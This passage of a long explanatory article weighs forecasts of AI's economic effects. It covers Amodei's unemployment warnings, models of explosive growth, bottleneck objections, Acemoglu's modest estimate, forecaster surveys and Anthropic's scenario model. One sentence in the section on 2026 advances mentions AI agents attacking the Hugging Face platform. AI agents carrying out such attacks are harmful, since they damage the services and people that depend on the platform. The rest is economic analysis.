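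To support the claim about general substitution, Amodei argues that AI developers can fill gaps in what their products do in a way that makers of other machines could not. If a machine makes widgets but a person must load the raw material, that person still has a job, and can make 100 times as many widgets if loading takes 1 percent of the old effort. But AI companies find out what a model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, for example, and Amodei says developers often fix such weaknesses within months.

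A wrong number of fingers is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI model made a good judgment about a client or a lawsuit. Developers may therefore close gaps in judgment more slowly. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and pointed out in July, as Lichtenberg reported, that there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles all the tasks. This is evidence against AI already being a general substitute for human labor, but Amodei's claim is about the technology's future. McCrory said in June that AI was "not yet" such a substitute and might be on its way to becoming one.

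The claim about breadth is easier to accept. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. A graduate who couldn't find work in law because of AI could go into consulting instead, unless consulting firms had stopped hiring for the same reason.

Amodei adds that AI tends to progress from lower to higher levels of ability within each field, and that Anthropic's models have gone from mediocre to very strong programmers. He worries that it will therefore displace people of lower intellectual ability, who can't solve the problem by learning another trade, and leave them as an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". Clark's worry is different, because junior lawyers lack experience, which they can acquire if someone hires them.

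Amodei notes that in about two years models went from barely being able to complete a line of code to writing nearly all of some engineers' code. But he concedes that this speed alone only makes the transition more painful, and that employment could still recover afterwards.

Any argument for lasting unemployment therefore depends most on the claim about new work. If that claim is wrong, even fast and broad automation would end as earlier automation did, with people in jobs that had not existed before. The forecast for the next few years does not depend on the claim, since unemployment could reach 10 percent for a time just because millions of people were looking for new work at once.

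### The objection from history

Technology has destroyed jobs for centuries without leaving most people idle. After Amodei's first warning, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban replied that the United States once had more than two million secretaries, and predicted that new companies would increase total employment (CNN, 2025). *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports a related argument from Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He distinguishes a software engineer's task, writing code, from the job's purpose, solving problems and noticing new needs. He also argues that people who predict disaster treat the demand for code as fixed, when the world could use vastly more of it.

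Some critics assumed that Amodei had fallen for what economists call the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He answers by recounting the history of American farming. About 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. Better plows made farmers more productive, threshing machines took over parts of the job, and farmers' wages rose because they still did the rest. Farm employment collapsed only when machines could do nearly everything, and people then moved to factories and later to offices.

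He replies that this worked because people remained better than machines at the next kind of job. A threshing machine could not run a factory line or keep the accounts. AI that matched people's general mental abilities could do the new jobs too. A bookkeeper who loses data entry to AI might find work checking the AI's entries, but only until another AI model can check them more cheaply.

This argument is a good reason not to treat the historical record as a guarantee. It doesn't show that the future will differ from the past, because it depends on AI that does not yet exist. Huang's distinction also holds for now, since a person who understands what a customer needs still has an advantage. Whether that advantage lasts depends on the same open question as Clark's returns on intuition.

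Even if AI became better than people at all office work, they might still find other jobs, such as the physical work that nurses and electricians do. Amodei replies that machines already do much physical labor and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots, though he admits that moving to physical work may delay job losses for a while. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch. He says many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. He accepts that some jobs will need a person, but doubts that there are enough of them.

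The most theoretical defense is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring a secretary, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. By the same logic, people could still have work even if AI were better at everything. Amodei objects that if AI were thousands of times as productive, the trouble of dealing with people could outweigh the gain, and that wages might be very low. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no client has a reason to pay a person more. Few people would accept that wage, and minimum wage laws forbid it, so the result would look much like unemployment. People would be better protected if computing power remained scarce, because AI work would then stay expensive.

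### Self-interest and slow adoption

CNN called Amodei a "salesman" who benefits when his product looks inevitable and frighteningly powerful, and noted that the first warning came days after Anthropic had released a major new model. Huang suspects a different motive, telling Axios (2026) in July 2026 that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", though he did not name Anthropic. Huang also has an interest, since Nvidia sells AI chips and public fear could restrict its market.

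In the first interview, Amodei answered the charge of hype by asking skeptics to consider what would happen if the warnings were right. He also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was plainly against his economic interest. In June 2026 he rejected the view that AI merely needs "better marketing" and said that people worry because the risks are real.

Asking "what if they're right?" gives a reason to prepare, but no reason to think the forecast likely. Suspicion about the forecasters' motives doesn't make the forecast unlikely either, because self-interest could explain both alarming and reassuring messages. Lichtenberg, for example, wondered whether Amodei's softer tone in May also served the company, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Amodei returned to the alarming message a month later.

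A false alarm would also do harm. Huang fears that such warnings will scare students away from software engineering when the country needs more engineers. An economist told Platformer that the forecasters dismiss American workers' resilience, but she wanted the government to plan for AI job losses because the United States is badly prepared for mass unemployment.

Amodei expects some companies to take years to adopt AI, although other critics say he assumes they will adopt it as soon as it works. He says this is why he allowed up to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs, even though he expects AI to be capable of most jobs much sooner. He also argues that slow firms offer their employees limited safety, because startups with few staff could take their customers. That is plausible in software, but a startup can't replace a hospital or a city government as easily.

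### What the Institute's economists found

In the Institute's scenario model, unemployment rises beyond typical recession levels only in the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own, firms adopt it quickly, and it creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. These assumptions are close to Amodei's premises. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, but unemployment stays within its historical range, partly because people continue to do most of that work without AI.

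According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about how seriously to take the extreme case. Some considered it a thought experiment, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. But more than one objected that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

People who share Amodei's fears can also point to two omissions that could make the model's unemployment estimates too low. The model has no highly capable robots, so displaced office workers can still move into physical jobs, and it ignores the further jobs lost when people without wages spend less. It also leaves out government policy, which could reduce unemployment. Clark told NPR that growth on that scale would give governments options that are "unimaginable today" and that they should "get ready to spend".

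McCrory, who helped build the model, does not rule out an extreme outcome if AI begins to automate innovation, but he disagrees with Amodei about when to expect it. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Amodei's original five-year forecast runs until May 2030.

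## The case that AI will bring unprecedented economic growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century. People who expect "unprecedented" growth from AI usually mean 10 percent or more. Output doubles about every 35 years at 2 percent growth and about every 7 years at 10 percent. China grew at about 10 percent for three decades, but mostly by adopting technology that richer countries already had. No country has grown that fast by inventing its own technology.

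| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 times as high |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 11 times |
| 15 percent (about the rate in the Institute's most extreme scenario) | 5 years | 33 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

Steady growth is fairly new. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out its speeding up again. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. That loop broke once richer families stopped having more children. AI could restart it, because a firm can turn extra revenue into more AI workers much faster than a society can raise more people.

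### Automating production

Capital and labor currently depend on each other. An accounting firm that buys every bookkeeper a second computer does not get twice as much bookkeeping. The number of workers therefore limits output, and investment does not create more workers.

Trammell and Korinek's review covers what happens if AI and robots remove this limit. In the simplest case, machines can do everything that people do:

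Y = aK + bL

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and *a* and *b* are what one machine and one worker each produce in a year. Suppose machines worth $100 make $100 of goods a year without workers, a fifth of that output goes into new machines, and 5 percent of the old ones wear out. Even without new ideas, the stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year, and output soon grows almost as fast. If *a* keeps rising too, so does the growth rate.

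The result depends on how productive the machines are. The US economy now produces about $40 of output for every $100 of capital. At that ratio, the same calculation gives growth of only 3 percent, so faster growth would require cheaper machines or much more saving in addition to full automation.

Limited land, energy and minerals could slow this growth. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources and humanity's energy use equals less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching Earth. In the version of their model with limited resources, the long-run growth rate is TFP growth divided by (1 − capital's share of income). If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year when capital's share is a third, and by 20 percent when it is 95 percent.

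### Automating research

The other route to fast growth is to make new ideas arrive faster. Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the level of technology, meaning how much the economy can produce with given inputs.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to extra effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
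- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.
- c is a constant that fits the equation to the data.

While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. In the long run, technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that number. If AI does the research, R depends on how many computers the economy can afford, and better technology makes it able to afford more. With a constant population, R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

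growth rate of technology = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, which economists call "explosive" growth, but growth fades if λ is smaller.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. When technology doubles, research effort doubles too, but ideas become only 1.4 times as hard to find, so technology grows 1.4 times as fast. If the first doubling took 10 years, the next would take about 7 and the one after that 5. All the doublings, including the first, would fit into about 34 years, at which point technology in the equation becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could get there, but growth could become extremely fast before physical limits stopped it.

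If β is 3, close to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 estimate for the US economy, each doubling of technology makes ideas eight times as hard to find, and growth falls to a quarter of its earlier rate. AI could then do all the world's research without causing a growth explosion. This is why Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effects of automating production than about those of automating research alone.

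However, the ratio of λ to β varies widely between fields. It is about one third for the whole economy, but Trammell and Korinek put it above 1 for software and at roughly 5 for computer chips, assuming chip research gained nothing from other industries. It might also be higher for AI researchers than for human ones, because a laboratory could run many copies of its best model instead of hiring less able people as it grows. Even without a lasting explosion, there could be a burst of progress. If software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

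AI already does some research work. Trammell and Korinek cite the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, for which Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Such predictions require only a computer, but much of the research that raises output also requires experiments.

Automating production and research together makes a growth explosion much more likely. If AI does all the research, growth explodes in Trammell and Korinek's model when λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, where α is capital's share of income from production. With λ at 1 and β at 3, capital's share would have to rise from about 40 percent today to more than two thirds. If machines could also do all the work in production, growth would explode for almost any values of λ and β.

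### How much automation it would take

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, for example when better chips speed up work on software, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

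The researchers need only a few numbers to apply this condition: the labor share, how fast returns to research diminish in each field, and how much of the work AI does there. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same research, they calculate that AI would meet the condition by taking over just 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in chip research count several times as much as tasks in ordinary production because chip research has kept producing gains for so long.

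In one simulation, which is not a forecast, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years. An economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. The 13 percent and six-year figures both depend on the assumption that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important part of the economics of AI.

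### Who expects it, and on what assumptions

Tom Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, was among the first to quantify the idea. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he estimated in 2021 that there was a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for the economy to be growing 30 percent a year by 2100.

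Forecasts have since become bolder. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It assumes that robots will do general physical labor as well as a typical person by about 2030. Two other models, from the research group Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, predict that research will be almost fully automated in only a few years and that rapid growth will follow. Trammell and Korinek call parts of both models speculative.

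Other forecasts are about AI progress, which need not raise economic output at the same rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI does the research. It gives about 65 percent for better chip designs alone and about 80 percent for building more chips. These are the researchers' judgments, which nobody can yet check against an example.

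Many economists take the possibility of unprecedented growth seriously without predicting it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Korinek, who helped organize the statement, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog".

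### The tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the drug would still take seven years. Robots might speed up the laboratory work, but patients would still need time to respond to treatment, and regulators would still have to decide whether the drug was safe.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". The objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent figure assumes that σ is 1. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit how much the others can add to output. Anthropic now employs Jones and Korinek, leading economists on opposite sides of this argument.

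They then ask what would happen if AI performed some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 2 percent. If AI took over all office work that people can do remotely, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth. That gain would be 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from past data.

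History gives the objection some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Yet growth did not explode, and capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. If σ had been 1, so much automation should have raised that share far more. One weakness of this evidence is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

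Even economists who stress bottlenecks, such as Jones and Tonetti, have a scenario with unprecedented growth. In their model, growth accelerates when automation also speeds up research. It reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.

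### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is that the weak links will not last. Bayesian Investor argues that σ will matter much less once capable robots exist, because human labor will no longer hold the economy back. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Both arguments are sound in theory, but they depend on how fast automation happens, and building millions of robots is much harder than copying software.

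*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that firms would have strong reasons to focus their research on the tasks that were still slow, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve productivity across all tasks. AI might also help scientists choose better experiments and so need fewer. That would help with the drug in the example, but only up to a point, because even a well-chosen trial takes time.

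Research may be limited by judgment as well as laboratory time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but that people still decide which matrix to invert. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers cannot raise growth above a certain rate. Growth also has an economic limit, because companies invest in new products expecting to profit before a rival overtakes them. If AI made every product obsolete within weeks, fewer companies would invest.

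Current statistics cannot settle whether AI will cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 showed none of the changes one would expect beforehand, such as accelerating growth or a sharply rising share of computers in investment. But they note that an explosion starting in research would come with very little warning. That is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove until late.

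### What it would mean for wages

Total pay equals output multiplied by the labor share, and very fast growth would probably raise output and lower the labor share. If output rose tenfold while the labor share fell from 60 to 12 percent, total pay would double. If the share fell to 3 percent instead, total pay would halve.

The effect on wages depends on how closely machines can replace people. In Trammell and Korinek's review, wages rise quickly if people remain even slightly better suited to some work, because abundant machines make that work more valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate. If land and energy are limited as well, wages can fall toward zero. Investors might also put their money into robots instead of the equipment that makes workers productive.

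Wages could also rise for years before they fell, a pattern Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in a 2024 model. As AI takes over more of bookkeepers' tasks, they can spend all their time on the rest, and that time becomes more valuable. But once AI can do every task, clients will pay a bookkeeper no more than the AI costs, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

The weak links that slow growth, the tasks machines can't do, also protect workers. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario where some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, but nearly all income goes to labor. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and capital receives nearly all the income. So someone who expects 30 percent growth because machines will do all the work has little reason to expect most people to keep their jobs.

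Trammell and Korinek agree with Amodei that new kinds of work would not necessarily help, because sufficiently capable machines could do those too. Korinek suggests exceptions, including childcare, sports, the arts and religious services, where customers may want a human even if a machine could do the job just as well.

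## The case that the effects will be gradual and modest

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of less than 1 percent over ten years, on top of growth from other causes. Many who share this outlook expect AI itself to keep improving quickly, but argue that firms, regulators and workers will need decades to make full use of it.

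### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu set out the estimate in 2024 and published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule named after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's costs that AI affects × average cost saving on that share

A large saving in a small part of the economy raises overall productivity only slightly. For example, if bookkeeping made up 1 percent of the economy and AI cut its cost by 30 percent, overall productivity would rise by about 0.3 percent.

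Acemoglu's inputs appear in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator. For every $100 of output, they work out as follows:

- AI could affect tasks worth $20.
- Within ten years, it is profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks, worth $4.60.
- Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of that, or $2.46.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost, or 66 cents.

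TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by more, about 1.5 percent over the decade, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
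| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Even the higher result is only about 0.7 percentage points a year, far below the growth rates of 10 percent or more that other economists consider possible.

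However, the formula leaves out the main route to explosive growth. It is accurate only for fairly small changes, and Acemoglu applies it assuming that AI works by making existing tasks cheaper. The gain could be far larger if AI made research much faster or created valuable new products. The calculation therefore shows that cheaper office work might matter little, but it can't rule out a growth explosion.

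### Inputs from before AI agents

All three of Acemoglu's figures about AI come from research on older systems. The 20 percent builds on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks language models of GPT-4's generation could speed up. The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied where computer vision software would cost less than the workers who inspect things by eye now. The 27 percent is the average of two results, one for people writing with ChatGPT and one for customer support staff with an AI assistant. In both cases a person did the job with AI's help, so neither result measures the effect of an agent that does the whole job from one instruction.

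Acemoglu has not revised the estimate. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* reports that he called it "no more than a guesstimate" in a July 2026 essay. Inc. Russia reports that he admits models have improved faster than he expected but thinks the forecast broadly holds, because there are still few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change production.

His explanation of the numbers has changed, though. In Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he said that AI could automate or greatly assist about 20 percent of the economy, and that he arrived at 5 percent because much of this would not be profitable. In the July essay, he instead reasons from the spread of electricity and computers that firms will automate only a quarter of the exposed work within ten years. Better AI is therefore less likely to undermine the estimate, but the estimate now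 depends more on a historical comparison than on measured costs.

The essay appeared in a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, promoted the essay and called people's fears for their jobs overblown. Inc. Russia notes that he had predicted in May that AI would reach human level in most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

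### AI as a "normal technology"

The best-known argument for a long delay comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, through institutions that people control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean that AI's effects will be small. That September, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable either.

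Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, useful products built with them, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital still has to find out whether a product works on its own patients. One of their examples is software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospital use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to keep adoption well behind what is technically possible in areas where mistakes can kill people.

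Reorganization takes time even where safety is not at stake. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and retrained their staff. Acemoglu also compares AI with electricity, noting that New York and London had central power stations by the early 1880s but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

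In an afternoon, an accounting firm could buy AI that matches invoices. The firm would then have to decide who checks the results, who answers to the tax authorities for a mistake, and what to charge clients who used to pay by the hour. Until it has made those decisions, its bookkeepers may finish early without the firm producing more.

Acemoglu adds that a product can be very accurate and still need a person. He has used Dragon dictation software since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version promised 99 percent accuracy, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. In the essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he argues that AI is still far from reliable enough to automate entire jobs.

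### What five groups of forecasters expect

Acemoglu's estimate is lower than most, but many economists share his expectation of a slow transition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

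Each person gave a best guess about the US economy, then a forecast for each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person does today.

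On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance, the slow one 39 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Yet their median forecast was that GDP would grow 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, about half a point above typical official and private forecasts. They expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 61 percent in 2030, largely because the population is aging.

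Karger and colleagues combined the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most results. The medians were:

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | GDP growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation in 2050 | The same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
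| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Some of these effects are modest only compared with explosive growth. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' forecasts imply an economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect, and about 10 million jobs lost to AI. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was still only 6 percent in that scenario, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The AI experts expected 8 percent.

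### Large advances, small effects

The economists thought substantial AI progress was more likely than not, but still predicted nearly normal growth. When Karger and colleagues asked why, the most common answer was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others pointed to trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. The economists expected generative AI to assist with only about 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by then, they expected it to assist with only 24 percent of working hours.

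In the survey, different views about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounted for 16 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Different views about the pace of AI progress accounted for only 0.3 percent, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. A more capable model may therefore do little to change these forecasts. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

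Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts well. It is less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI and robots that were already as cheap and reliable as people. Still, the economists raised their growth forecast for the rapid scenario only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. They may expect tasks that AI can't do to hold back growth, but the scenario leaves few such tasks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical figures shown in the survey may also have drawn people's answers toward past values.

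The range around the median is also wide. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined answers gave roughly a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. The sample has limits too, since most of the economists invited did not take part, and those who did were younger and less often cited than the rest. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

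### What AI's advances in 2026 change

Acemoglu's figures for exposed tasks and cost savings are out of date. They describe AI that helps with simple office work, while firms now give agents long programming and research tasks. He also argued in 2025 that models trained on existing data could only imitate human decision-makers and so would not get much better than them. That argument is weaker now because developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which lets the models find solutions that nobody has written down.

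Acemoglu's estimate of the gain over ten years rises to only about 3 percent with Aghion and Bunel's higher figures for exposure and savings but his own 23 percent for adoption. If firms used AI for every exposed task, the gain would be about 13 percent, or a little over 1 percentage point a year. Adoption therefore matters a great deal, and cheaper and more reliable models would help raise it by making more uses profitable.

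The point about reliability still holds where a mistake is expensive and hard to notice. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code, but a client may not discover a bad tax decision until an audit years later. Better models make such mistakes rarer, but they don't determine who is liable for them.

The arguments about institutions have weakened the least, because more capable AI does not shorten a drug trial or change a licensing rule, and employers still have to reorganize work. The comparison with electricity is weaker in one respect, because factories needed new wiring and motors, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires. But offices also had computers in 1987, and the productivity gains still took years to arrive.

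More capable agents could give governments a reason to slow adoption. After agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Acemoglu proposed confining AI to safe uses. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) objected that these limits would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few.

The available statistics mostly fit the gradual view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects on jobs and productivity, and most firms using AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson reads the same rise as a sign that the slow phase is ending, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He argues that a major technology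 can lower measured productivity at first, while firms reorganize, and raise it later. If he is right, today's weak figures are a poor guide to the size of the eventual gains.

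## How the Institute's model compares the possible outcomes

Acemoglu, Amodei and the economists who study explosive growth use different methods, which makes it hard to see exactly where they disagree. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fits their competing expectations into one model of the US economy up to 2030. A user enters a few beliefs about AI, such as how much office work it will be able to do, and the model calculates the resulting output, wages and unemployment. The paper compares three sets of beliefs, called modest, substantial and extreme change, and gives no probabilities for them.

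The scenario explorer, an online version of the model, lets anyone try other values. If nobody uses AI, the economy carries on as usual. The most extreme settings produce an economy 50 percent larger than today's, with nearly 30 percent unemployment, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*.

### The inputs

The model has two groups of workers. AI affects the tasks of cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 percent of workers, and leaves the tasks of all other occupations, such as building and cooking, as they were. Each task consists of many instances. Matching invoices to payments is a task, and doing it once for one client is an instance. Six inputs describe what AI does to this work:

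- *m*, affected tasks: the share of all the work people do that AI is able to do or help with.
- *d*, diffusion: the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- *a*, gain per task: how much cheaper AI makes each instance. It is a logarithm, so 0.30 means 35 percent more work for the same cost, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means more than twice as much.
- ψ (psi), automation share: the share of AI's work that it does outright, while a person does the rest with its help.
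- ρ (rho), reinstatement: how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.
- μ (mu), ease of changing occupation: how likely an unemployed bookkeeper is to be hired in the other group, compared with someone who already belongs to it.

| Input | Starting value | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, *m* | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
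| Diffusion, *d* | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | same as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement, ρ | same as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation, μ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The starting value of *m* comes from observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of how much of each occupation's work people already use Claude for. For *d*, Korinek and colleagues started from late-2025 government surveys in which 18 percent of firms used AI, then chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work. These values imply that AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10). By 2030 that share reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of work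 to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years.

The values for *a* are cautious compared with an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.6, which was based on conversations with Claude and means doing tasks about five times as fast. Trials in real workplaces found much smaller gains, so the paper starts at about a quarter of 1.6 and reaches only half of it in the extreme scenario.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, roughly offset automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but offset only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. The recent pattern continues in the modest scenario, while no new tasks appear in the extreme one.

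The explorer describes the extreme scenario as one where AI is better than people at most knowledge work and does nearly all of it "autonomously". That wording is easy to misread, because AI performs just under half of all cognitive work in the paper's numbers. AI can do 80 percent of cognitive work, and people use it for 60 percent of that. AI does nine tenths of its share without a person.

### From cheaper tasks to higher output

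The first step uses Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Acemoglu's estimate:

gain in TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

The 0.6 is labor's share of the economy's costs.

| Scenario | Calculation | Approximate gain | Exact gain in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
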